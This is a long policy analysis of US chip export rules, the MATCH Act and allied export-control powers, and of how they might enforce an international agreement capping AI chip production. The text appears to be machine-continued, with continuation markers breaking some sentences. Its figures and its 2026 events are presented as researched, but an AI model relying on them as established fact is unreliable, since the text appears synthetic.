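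Defenders of the controls can also point to the Foundation for American Innovation's estimate that the United States now has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent. American companies would probably have built far more data centres than Chinese ones anyway, so these figures overstate what export rules achieved. The fact that Chinese companies cannot openly order advanced AI chips from TSMC is better evidence.

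### Huawei's return and the difference between delay and prevention

Huawei returned to 5G phones after years of controls when it launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. TechInsights and Bloomberg took one apart and found a 7-nanometre processor made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. This is a serious objection to relying on US rules, because they had kept TSMC from supplying Huawei, but Huawei eventually got its chips from SMIC instead.

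Some defenders of the controls were unimpressed. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, argued that it "should be no surprise" that SMIC could supply such chips. There were good reasons to doubt that Huawei had caught up. SMIC had apparently used deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, and Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told The Japan Times (2023) that its process was "not efficient and not easily adapted to make smaller and faster chips". The process was also older than the 5-nanometre one TSMC had used to make Huawei's last flagship phone chip nearly three years earlier, in 2020.

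China is still far behind the US in AI chips. Huawei was reported to be making 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR processors in 2026, which the Foundation for American Innovation estimates at less than 1 percent of the output of US-designed chips after adjusting for quality. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so the delay has been long. But 750,000 is not a small number of chips, and output may grow as China's equipment makers improve.

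How useful a delay would be depends on the agreement. Three years might be enough if the rules only had to hold while allied parliaments deliberated, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took less than two years to enter into force. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. If an Ascend 950PR were worth a tenth of an Nvidia H100, a figure chosen only for illustration, a year's output would equal 75,000 H100s, enough for more than 4,600 clusters at the registration threshold of 16 H100s that they propose. Export rules can hold a rival to 1 percent of American production and still leave it with far more hardware than would be safe to ignore under such an agreement.

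The objection is much weaker if China is a party. Inspectors would then monitor SMIC under the agreement, and the remaining non-parties would have no comparable foundry to turn to. US denial could work against them for a long time, provided China did not sell them chips or equipment.

### A provision aimed at non-parties

BIS could assemble a provision for an AI agreement from parts it already uses. A hypothetical new provision could take its product scope from the existing rules on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. Its destination scope would cover two groups:

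- any country on a published list of non-parties;
- any chip plant or data centre, in any country, that the agreement's technical body had not certified.

BIS would add a licence requirement with a presumption of denial and update the lists as states joined and facilities passed or failed inspection. If SK Hynix wanted to sell HBM to a packaging plant in a non-party state, it would need a US licence, which BIS would normally refuse. If Malaysia were a party, a Taiwanese foundry with an order from a data centre there would still have to wait until the data centre was certified.

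Certification would reverse the Entity List's default. At present an exporter can often ship unless the buyer is on the list, so a banned buyer has an incentive to set up a new company under another name. Under the hypothetical provision, a new company could not receive chips until inspectors had approved its facility. Front companies would be less useful, though a certified data centre could still pass chips on to someone else.

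Governments considering whether to join would want removal from the denial list to be automatic once they ratified. The committee that runs the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. If BIS used the same procedure for countries, a single US department could keep a country on the denial list after it had ratified.

A more basic difficulty is that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would themselves be non-parties if they had not ratified. A provision that covered all non-parties would stop ASML from sending machines to Samsung's plants in South Korea and would keep AI chips out of Dutch data centres. To avoid cutting off countries whose cooperation it needed, BIS would have to create a third category, for countries that had not joined but whose companies were expected to comply, and exempt those countries from the denial rule. Chips could then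 flow into them without the monitoring that parties accept. Certifying individual facilities would reduce this problem, but only if the host government let the technical body in.

### The remaining duties

With that exemption, the provision could meet most of an AI agreement's requirements for denying supply, the duty for which Huawei is the model, but it would do much less to fulfill the other five duties.

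US rules could partly provide production reporting and chip tracking. BIS can make reporting by exporters a condition of a licence or an exception, as it already does for some HBM. It could ask TSMC to report how many AI chips it shipped under each licence and where they went. But a total based on licences would leave out chips that needed no licence, so an authority could not use it to check whether a factory's whole output was on the register. Tracking would also become less reliable with each resale, because later owners might have little contact with American suppliers.

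A cap on output would be harder still. BIS could cap the number of chips it licenses each year, but that would restrict exports rather than production, so a manufacturer could still stockpile chips or sell them at home. BIS could also withhold tools and spare parts from a plant that made too many, but this would be slow and would affect all the other chips the plant made.

BIS has no general power to send inspectors into a Korean factory or to limit the size of a training run in Tokyo. A defender of US rules could reply that BIS could do both through certification. A data centre that wanted new chips would have to agree by contract to admit inspectors and accept a ceiling on training, and this would not require a vote in the Diet. This is probably the best argument for extending the Huawei method beyond denial, and certification might work for data centres that need new hardware every few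 years. It would have little effect on an operator that already had enough chips for its planned run. A company's consent also would not bind its government. The Japanese government could refuse visas to the inspectors or forbid companies to show them sensitive data, and BIS could respond only by cutting off facilities that had been willing to comply.

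## The case that US rules work as pressure on allies to legislate

BIS cannot order Japan to admit inspectors, but it can make delay expensive for Japanese companies and then withdraw its own rules once Japan has adopted similar ones. People who hold this view value the foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) chiefly as a threat. They want the lasting control to be a Dutch or Japanese rule that local officials enforce and that stays in force if BIS changes its regulations. The Foundation for American Innovation's support for the MATCH Act fits this view better than full replacement, because the act would apply US rules only where allies had failed to match them.

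The US government has offered allies a version of this bargain three times since 2022, and Congress may soon write a fourth into law. All four concern Russia or China, so they are evidence about an AI agreement only by analogy.

### The Russia exemptions

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS issued two new FDPRs. One covered a wide range of foreign-made goods going to Russia, and the other covered almost anything made with specified US technology for Russian military buyers. Under these rules, a German toolmaker could have needed a US licence to sell to Russia. But BIS exempted exports from 32 countries that had adopted substantially similar controls or said they intended to: the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For most foreign-made goods, companies there dealt only with their own licensing offices.

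South Korea was missing from the list. Its government had promised to join international sanctions but had not yet committed to controls as broad as the American ones, and Korean manufacturers worried about having to apply to Washington for licences. On 28 February Seoul told the United States that it would block exports of strategic goods to Russia, and its trade minister went to Washington that week. By 4 March, eight days after the rules began, the United States had agreed to the exemption. Korean controls on 57 more kinds of goods took effect on 26 March, so South Korea won the exemption by committing to controls that were not yet in force.

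The South Korean case is good evidence that the prospect of an exemption can speed up an ally's decision, but it was an easy test because Russia bought less than 2 percent of South Korea's exports in 2021, while China bought about a quarter. Most of the other exempt governments had decided to punish Russia for their own reasons, and the exemption mainly spared their companies a second licence application.

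### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to control

When BIS restricted American chipmaking equipment for advanced Chinese plants in October 2022, it did not write an FDPR covering Dutch or Japanese machines. The US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on 27 January 2023. They never published a text, so the best guide to what they agreed is the export controls the Netherlands and Japan later adopted.

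| In force | Government | Equipment newly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and mask inspection |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, certain deposition tools, and protective covers for EUV masks with the equipment to make them |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion DUV models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
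| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection equipment |

Immersion machines print through a thin layer of water, which lets them produce finer patterns than other DUV machines. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules. Japan requires a licence for every destination but has an easier procedure for about 40 friendly countries and regions, and the Dutch government decides case by case.

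The Dutch and Japanese governments both acted through ministerial regulations under existing export laws, so neither the States General nor the Diet had to pass a new statute. The January 2023 understanding therefore shows that pressure can get ministers to act when they already have the necessary powers, but it is little evidence of whether pressure can get a parliament to legislate.

The Dutch controls of September 2024 are clearer evidence of pressure than those of 2023. In October 2023 BIS applied a zero de minimis threshold to ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography machines, so ASML needed US permission for some sales to advanced Chinese plants. This narrow US rule led the Netherlands to control the two models itself less than a year later, without further action by BIS. The Dutch controls ended the threshold's effect on those models, and ASML announced that it would apply for these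 licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

It is harder to tell how much the threat of an FDPR contributed to the original understanding. The Dutch government had withheld permission for ASML to send EUV machines to China since 2019, after American lobbying but without any US rule of this kind. Dutch ministers also had their own security concerns, so they may have needed less pressure than a government that disagreed with Washington.

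### Who escaped the December 2024 rules

In December 2024 BIS finally wrote FDPRs for foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but it exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and other partners. The exemption depends on which country the machine ships from and where the exporter is headquartered.

Suppose a Japanese company makes the same covered etching tool in Japan and in Malaysia, and a plant in China orders one from each factory. The tool from Japan needs no US licence under these provisions because Japan is on BIS's list, but the tool from Malaysia does. The exemption would not cover a Chinese-owned company shipping from Japan.

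The rule does not exempt South Korea, although press reports in the summer of 2024 said that it would be exempt too. BIS's list of 33 exempt countries, most of them European, leaves out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. A Korean toolmaker selling covered equipment to a restricted Chinese plant therefore had to apply to Washington for a license, while a Dutch competitor applied only to The Hague.

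The US may have exempted Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, because the first two had adopted their own equipment controls and South Korea had adopted nothing comparable. The exemption would then be a reward for matching US rules. But the list of exempt countries also includes some, such as Iceland and Latvia, that have no important part in this industry, so it looks partly like a list of close partners. BIS also does not require exempt governments to keep meeting any standard. If the Netherlands began to approve more sales to China, it would stay exempt until BIS amended the rule.

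### The MATCH Act's deadlines

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would add a test and a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026. As introduced, the bill would give Commerce and State officials 60 days after enactment to list the equipment and Chinese plants they intend to cover. They would begin talks with allied supplier countries at once, and at 90 days would brief Congress on incentives and on which allies had not acted.

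At 150 days the officials would have to certify that every allied supplier had imposed matching controls, or other controls "having the same practical effect". If they could not, they would have to give Congress a list of the countries without such controls. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls. The secretaries of defence and energy would have to agree, and Congress would receive a report on what officials had done to prevent Chinese stockpiling in the meantime.

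Without the certification, US rules would apply to exports from the listed countries. BIS would impose countrywide controls on the covered equipment, including every immersion DUV machine, and would prohibit exporting anything that US rules could reach to the covered plants. That includes any machine with a chip presumed to be made with US technology, so nearly all modern machines would be covered. Existing plants in China that foreign companies still own, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.

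The bill would also require a US licence for all servicing at the covered plants, and BIS would deny applications. Read literally, this requirement is not limited to the listed countries. If Japan met the deadline and the Netherlands missed it, a Japanese company could still need a US licence to repair its machine in Shanghai.

Once an ally complied, officials could remove or modify the controls on its exports, but would not have to. If they later found that the ally had materially weakened its own controls, they would have to reimpose the US ones within 60 days. The whole act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* seems to go too far in saying the bill could be nearly permanent. The act would still limit the executive's discretion while it lasted, and ChinaTalk notes that BIS has not substantively updated its chip controls since December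 2024. Allies may take a threat more seriously if officials are legally required to carry it out.

In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered a more lenient version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would give officials 90 days for the list, 120 days for a report on the talks and 240 days for the final decision, with one extension of up to 60 days. Allies would have to apply a presumption of denial to exports to covered plants instead of refusing every application, and servicing would need a licence but would not face a policy of denial. The substitute is tougher in other ways, since BIS would write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the rules and penalties, and an ally's lax licensing could trigger reimposition even if its regulations had not changed. The committee amended the text further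 and approved it by 36 to 8, according to The Lobby News' *MATCH Act*.

Japan's 2023 controls took effect 177 days after the January understanding, and the Dutch controls after 217 days. Both governments would have missed a 150-day deadline, but a 90-day extension would have been enough for either. Counted from the US rules of October 2022, the Netherlands took 329 days, longer than even the committee's maximum of 300. These were also only ministerial regulations, which are much quicker to adopt than a statute.

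### From committee to the defence bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. The House passed its version that month by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). In November three House committee chairs publicly asked for the MATCH Act to be included in the final package.

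On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day that leaders in both chambers had already agreed. At that point Congress had neither released the final package nor voted on it, so the Act was not yet law. Its chances looked good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

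The final deadlines were also still unknown. Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes, but the bill had several versions. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate bill gives allies 150 days and a possible 90 more. That matches the House bill as introduced but not the committee's substitute. The Senate bill also requires US rules only if further delay would materially undermine national security, so an administration might be able to spare an ally. The one change Eastland describes would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines, replacing an outright ban.

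### Machines already in China

By the end of 2026, US pressure had helped bring most of the leading Dutch and Japanese equipment under those countries' own licensing. It had much less effect on machines that Chinese plants already owned. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment at advanced Chinese plants. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do, including models they could no longer sell there.

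This is a large gap because a lithography machine needs constant attention. The manufacturer's engineers work at the plant full time to calibrate the machine, update its software and replace parts such as lasers. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would therefore have little immediate effect on them. IO+ estimates that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese plants (the share of chips that are usable) would fall within 12 to 18 months.

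ChinaTalk doubts that a servicing ban would stop these plants, because many of the engineers are Chinese citizens whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally, and a chipmaker could offer them more money to stay. Parts would be harder to replace than people. ASML's San Diego subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply the lasers, and ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to show whether they could continue, though US rules already cover many of Cymer's parts. A Chinese supplier, RSLaser, might replace some of them.

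October 2022 provided a partial test, when American toolmakers withdrew support from advanced Chinese plants. Less than a year later, SMIC's 7-nanometre processor appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Losing some of its suppliers' engineers evidently did not stop SMIC, but it still had ASML's engineers, and Chinese substitutes are weakest in lithography. A complete ban on support would probably reduce output gradually, which might be enough to limit China's total number of AI chips but not to close a plant by a particular date.

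The servicing question also shows that pressure is harder to apply when the ally has more to lose. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. The Dutch government responded by trying to stop the bill in Congress, and its trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). South Korea, with far less at stake, had made its commitment on Russia within days.

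### A deadline for joining an AI agreement

Congress could adapt the MATCH Act's design to an AI agreement, though nobody has introduced such a bill. Under such a bill, officials would identify the chips, memory and equipment that the agreement covered and begin talks with each producing country. At the deadline, they would either certify that the country had joined or put it on a list of countries that had not. BIS would then end the listed country's exemptions and require US licences for its exports to non-parties. When the country ratified, BIS would withdraw the requirement and leave export licensing to that country's own officials.

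Congress would first have to decide what counted as joining. If it copied the phrase about controls with the same practical effect, the Netherlands could avoid US rules by passing its own export law, without ratifying the agreement. That might be enough for lithography machines, since the Netherlands' main role in the agreement would be to withhold them from non-parties. South Korea would have to do more than pass an export law, because the MIRI draft would also require inspectors in its memory plants and limits on AI training. To secure those commitments, Congress would have to insist on ratification or on a Korean statute that covered them.

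But US export rules alone would give South Korea little reason to accept the extra duties. Suppose China stays outside the agreement. If South Korea joins, it must stop selling HBM to China, admit inspectors and limit training by its own companies. If it refuses, BIS stops the HBM sales anyway, but nobody inspects the plants and Korean companies can train without the agreement's limits. Korean companies lose the Chinese market either way, so refusing is less burdensome. The MATCH Act avoids this problem because it calls for little from allies beyond the export and servicing controls that the United States would otherwise impose.

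If China joined, the threat would be weaker still. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, which is why losing that market matters so much to the Dutch government. The remaining non-parties would buy few advanced machines, so restricting sales to them would cost the Netherlands almost nothing. A MATCH-style threat against allied exports would therefore put the least pressure on allies under the MIRI draft, in which the United States and China lead together.

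Washington would need a penalty that applied to the producing country itself. It could treat a country that refused to join as an ordinary non-party and withhold AI chips, American tools and spare parts from it. This would be very costly for South Korea, but it would also disrupt the supply of HBM that Nvidia depends on, since Micron could not quickly replace SK Hynix and Samsung. Korean negotiators would know this and might doubt that the United States would follow through.

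A narrower penalty would be more believable. BIS could keep allowing exports to Korean chip plants but refuse licences for AI chips going to large data centres in South Korea until the country joined the agreement. That would limit the domestic training that inspectors could not yet check, without disrupting memory production. This is close to Belfield's idea of making access to chips the reward for joining. The penalty would have less effect on a country that already had large clusters or could design its own AI chips, and the Korean government could still retaliate by restricting HBM exports.

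The timetable would also have to be longer than the MATCH Act's. Even 240 days would be short for a parliament considering inspections and limits on domestic companies. Congress could allow an extension if a government had signed the agreement, submitted it to parliament and introduced export controls under existing powers. Meanwhile, US rules could cover any exports that those controls missed, giving non-parties less chance to stockpile.

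A government deciding whether to ratify would want assurance that ratification would end US control over its exports. The MATCH Act's wording would give little assurance, because officials may remove controls when an ally complies but must reimpose them if it weakens its rules. An act supporting an AI agreement could require BIS to withdraw its licence requirement within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after a country ratified. The agreement's technical body, rather than BIS alone, could then decide whether a later breach justified restoring the requirement.

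## The case that producing countries must bind themselves

On a third view, an AI agreement needs promises from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because only a government with authority over a factory can search it, prosecute its managers or pass laws about what it makes. US export rules might help enforce those promises but could not replace them.

Most of the evidence comes from work on export controls against China, so applying it to an AI agreement is an extrapolation. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park 2026) argues that the United States cannot slow China's technological progress much without help from the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston 2025) surveys what those allies' laws allowed as of March 2025.

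### Dutch, German, Japanese and Korean powers

Export control laws can require a licence for goods on a list, for sales to named buyers, for certain uses, or for services such as engineering advice. BIS has all four powers and can apply them to a single country. Allen and Goldston found that allied governments could add chips and equipment to their lists but had much narrower powers over buyers, uses and services. The table combines their findings with later changes in Japan and South Korea.

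| Country | Listed goods | Named buyers | Uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU list and national additions | None, except through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Germany | EU list and national additions | None, except through sanctions | As in the Netherlands | As in the Netherlands |
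| Japan | International lists and national additions | Buyers of concern over weapons of mass destruction or, since October 2025, conventional weapons | Weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | International lists, AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Buyers under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |

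The most relevant gap in Dutch controls is in services. The Dutch government can refuse a licence for a lithography machine, but it does not treat advanced chip production as a weapons use. An ASML engineer could therefore advise an AI chip plant in a non-party state, as long as the engineer supplied no controlled parts, software or technology. The Dutch additions of April 2025 expanded the equipment list but left this gap open. Allen and Goldston think European governments could close it by interpreting their existing rules more broadly, as BIS did in October 2022.

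Germany matters because Carl Zeiss makes optics for ASML's EUV machines. German officials told Allen and Goldston that their export controls apply in principle to every destination, and that restricting a single country requires sanctions. EU sanctions need unanimity among member states, so Germany would struggle to adopt a formal ban on a list of non-parties. It could get much the same result by requiring a licence for every destination and denying licences for non-parties case by case.

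Japan's law does little to control goods that Japanese companies make abroad. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and some other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the FDPR. A Japanese toolmaker could respond similarly to an AI agreement by shipping from a factory in a country that had not joined.

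Japan has since tightened its controls on exports from its own territory. According to Baker McKenzie, exporters have needed a licence since 9 October 2025 for some unlisted goods, including integrated circuits, if they see a significant risk that the buyer will use them to develop conventional weapons. The firm also reports that Japan added 87 names to its list of suspect buyers on the same day, bringing the total to 835. These controls would still not cover a civilian data centre training a dangerous model unless officials connected it to weapons.

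South Korea has changed the most. Allen and Goldston reported that it had not yet joined the Dutch and Japanese in restricting advanced chip technology beyond the international lists. By July 2026 it controlled AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice on Export* (2026), a note from the Korean law firm BKL, describes a plan to drop the connection threshold from 1 September and control more chipmaking equipment. The United States dropped its connection threshold in October 2023, after Nvidia sold Chinese customers chips with slower connections.

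HBM is the Korean product that matters most to an AI agreement, and BKL does not mention it among the main changes. South Korea's list of banned buyers is no substitute, because it follows UN sanctions and so would not cover an ordinary Chinese AI company.

Even so, missing legal powers explain only part of the difference between US and allied controls. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they once thought would need new ones. A willing government can expand its controls considerably. Korea increased the number of items that need a licence under its catch-all controls on Russia from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 in 2026, according to the law firm Hwawoo. Allen and Goldston conclude that allies have most or all of the authority they need to tighten their controls, and that capacity and political will also matter.

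This weakens the case for ratification as a way to control exports, since ministers could stop most of the relevant shipments without it. The case is stronger for duties that apply inside a producing country, because export licensing gives officials little power over chips that are never exported.

### What ratification would add

Ratification would give a producing country a duty to every other party. Suppose SK Hynix sold HBM to a buyer in a non-party state without a US licence. Under the present rules, the company would have violated a US regulation, which BIS could choose whether to punish, but South Korea would not have broken any promise. If South Korea had ratified an AI agreement, any party could demand that it stop the sales, and it could not cite a gap in Korean law as an excuse. Under the Vienna Convention, a party particularly affected by a serious breach could also suspend its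 own obligations towards South Korea.

Ratification can also let a government use powers that its domestic law already contains. The 2016 text of South Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* lets the trade minister restrict exports, including their quantity and destination, to fulfil treaty obligations. The minister may also ask companies for data needed to honour a treaty concerning trade. These powers would help South Korea deny supply and report production. But officials may not disclose a company's business secrets without its consent, so South Korea might need a new law before it could give SK Hynix's production figures to an international body. A court might also decide that an agreement on AI was not a treaty concerning trade.

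Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry lists "executing treaties and other international agreements" among the purposes of its export controls (METI 2025). The Netherlands and Germany can add goods to their national export control lists on grounds of public security, with or without a treaty. A treaty would therefore add less to their export powers than to Japan's, though their parliaments would probably still have to legislate for inspections and limits on AI training.

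Local officials can investigate in ways that BIS cannot. Japan's ministry has an office that inspects exporters, and South Korea enforces its licensing rules through criminal law, according to the law firm Yulchon (2026). The Korean amendments would also help the authorities track goods after they are sold. If a foreign customer asked a Korean exporter to approve a resale, the exporter would have to consult the licensing authority first. If doubts arose about a buyer after the sale, the exporter would have to suspend further exports to that buyer and consult the authority.

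These offices would need more money and staff to police an AI agreement. BIS's 2024 budget was $222.4 million, nearly twice what Germany planned to give its export control office in 2025, and Allen and Goldston consider even the American budget inadequate. Ratification would give other parties a right to complain about weak enforcement, but it would not provide trained investigators.

National laws would also stay in place when Washington changed course. In March 2026, ten months after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department drafted a new licence requirement for almost all AI chip exports. According to the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI, 2026), the draft made transfers of more than 200,000 chips conditional on the recipient country agreeing to build AI data centres in the United States. Park adds that reported disagreements within the Trump administration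 over Nvidia's sales to China have raised doubts about US policy. If the Netherlands and South Korea had their own laws under a treaty, the United States could not end their controls by amending the EAR. The Dutch and Korean governments also change their policies, but to drop the controls they would have to withdraw from the treaty openly or violate it.

### Why China might want Dutch and Korean promises

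The following argument is based on treaty law and is not a position that Chinese officials have taken. Suppose China and the United States ratify an AI agreement that caps the world's output of AI chips, and the Netherlands and South Korea stay out. The United States promises to use its export rules to keep Dutch and Korean companies within the limits. That promise would not bind the Netherlands or South Korea, because neither would be a party to the agreement.

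China would then depend on BIS to restrain companies that supply China's main competitor. If SK Hynix produced more HBM for American data centres than the agreed limit allowed, BIS would have to act against a supplier that Nvidia needs. China would have no right to inspect the Korean plant and no claim against South Korea. It could complain only to the United States, which might reply that it had applied its rules correctly and that the Korean government had refused to cooperate.

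A treaty could give China more assurance by making the United States a guarantor. Any prohibited shipment by a Dutch or Korean company would count as an American breach, even if BIS had tried to stop it, and China could suspend some of its own duties in response. This might work for lithography machines, which are few and hard to hide, but the United States would accept responsibility for foreign factories that its officials could not freely enter. It would probably ask the Dutch and Korean governments for promises first.

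China might also object in principle to American jurisdiction over foreign companies. In August 2026 its justice ministry ruled that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction while investigating the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026). But China does not reject all extraterritorial rules, since its own 2024 export regulation allows it to control foreign goods made with Chinese technology, much as the FDPR does for American technology. Beijing might therefore tolerate US enforcement if it could apply similar rules of its own, which would leave Dutch and Korean companies answering to two foreign governments.

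### The cost of waiting for parliaments

Defenders of US rules can reply that all these benefits would arrive late, because ratification is slow and invites holdouts. Buyers would use the time to stockpile.

The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 show how damaging even a short delay can be. Both governments announced their plans in March, months before the rules took effect. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July of that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The timing suggests that buyers were rushing to import equipment before the controls took effect, though some of the increase may reflect ordinary growth in China's chip industry.

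The stockpiling problem is a good reason to have US rules or something similar in place before ratification. It is a weaker reason to skip ratification altogether, because the problem is greatest at the start, while China would need assurance for as long as the agreement lasts. Holdouts would also have less power if the agreement could take effect without them. In the meantime, governments could commit themselves in ways that don't require a parliament to approve the whole treaty.

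### Commitments short of ratification

The quickest option is a non-binding political commitment, in which ministers announce what they intend to do. This could already have some legal effect in South Korea, which amended its Foreign Trade Act in August 2024 so that the government could control goods agreed through "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as well as those on the established international lists. A political understanding among a few producing countries might therefore be enough for a Korean licence requirement on HBM. Because the understanding would not be a treaty, it would give the minister no treaty-based power to ask for production data, and China would have no legal claim if South Korea abandoned it.

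Political commitments can also be slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, is non-binding, but adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The unanimity rule causes this delay. To avoid it, a political commitment on AI would need a small group or a different decision rule.

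Matching national rules go further, because companies that break them face penalties at home. Allen and Goldston recommend this approach for controls on China, and it would also suit the export side of an AI agreement. But two countries can control the same machine and treat licence applications differently. The United States usually presumes that it will deny licences for controlled chips going to China, whereas Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption to its new equipment controls. The governments would therefore have to agree on how to decide applications as well as on which goods to control. Each government could still repeal its rules without breaking a commitment to the others.

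Provisional application comes closest to ratification. The Vienna Convention allows states to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or the negotiators agree. The duties are binding, but a state can normally end them by giving notice that it does not intend to join. South Korea could apply the articles on HBM exports from the day it signed, and leave inspections and training limits until the National Assembly had voted. Its lawyers would have to check whether a provisionally applied treaty counts under the Foreign Trade Act, which refers to treaties that the country has "signed and promulgated".

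Provisional application has a long precedent in trade law. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and they had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make it easier for the Netherlands or Japan to start early, but it would also excuse them from duties their laws did not yet cover. A government that already had access to chips through provisional application would have little reason to put the harder duties to its parliament. The agreement could limit this by ending provisional application after a fixed period, perhaps two years, and treating any country that had still not ratified as a non-party.

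## Chips made and used inside allied countries

Export licensing normally works by stopping chips at a border, and most AI chips cross at least one on the way to a data centre. But a chip made, sold and installed in South Korea never leaves the country. If US rules could not govern that chip, an AI agreement that relied on them would not limit an ally's own AI industry.

The EAR covers "in-country transfers" as well as exports across borders. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate these transfers for any item under US jurisdiction, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A sale of such an item between two Korean companies can therefore need an American licence.

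### A Korean chip in a Korean data centre

Suppose a Korean company designs an AI chip about as fast as Nvidia's H100 and has a foundry in South Korea make it. The designer sells 2,000 of the chips to a Korean cloud company, which installs them near Seoul and rents them to Korean customers. The example is realistic because the Korean start-up Rebellions already designs AI chips that Samsung makes.

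BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. The main control on AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). The Korean chip is well above that threshold. It also meets the production test in the advanced computing FDPR because the foundry uses American tools.

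Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required foundries and packaging companies anywhere to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips, unless BIS treats the chip's designer as "approved" or "authorized", as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Designers from South Korea can qualify as authorized, but those from Israel cannot. The requirement builds on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gave foundries and packaging companies extra procedures for checking advanced chips. If a Korean designer has neither status, a foundry apparently needs a US licence even to deliver the designer's chips to a Korean customer.

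The sale to the cloud company does not need a licence based on its destination, because South Korea is not one of the countries for which BIS requires one. The sale would need a licence if the cloud company had a Chinese parent or planned to rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

Once the chips are installed, US rules require little of an operator with only Korean customers. It doesn't have to register the chips, report its training runs or admit inspectors, all of which the MIRI draft would require in some form. US rules may also have a gap for large companies that design, make and use their own chips. If Samsung designed and made an AI chip for its own data centre, the end user would not change, so BIS might struggle to identify a transfer.

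### The worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have covered the Korean sale directly. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It extended the advanced computing FDPR to every destination, so that foreign-made chips could not avoid the requirement. It also controlled the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer has not published them.

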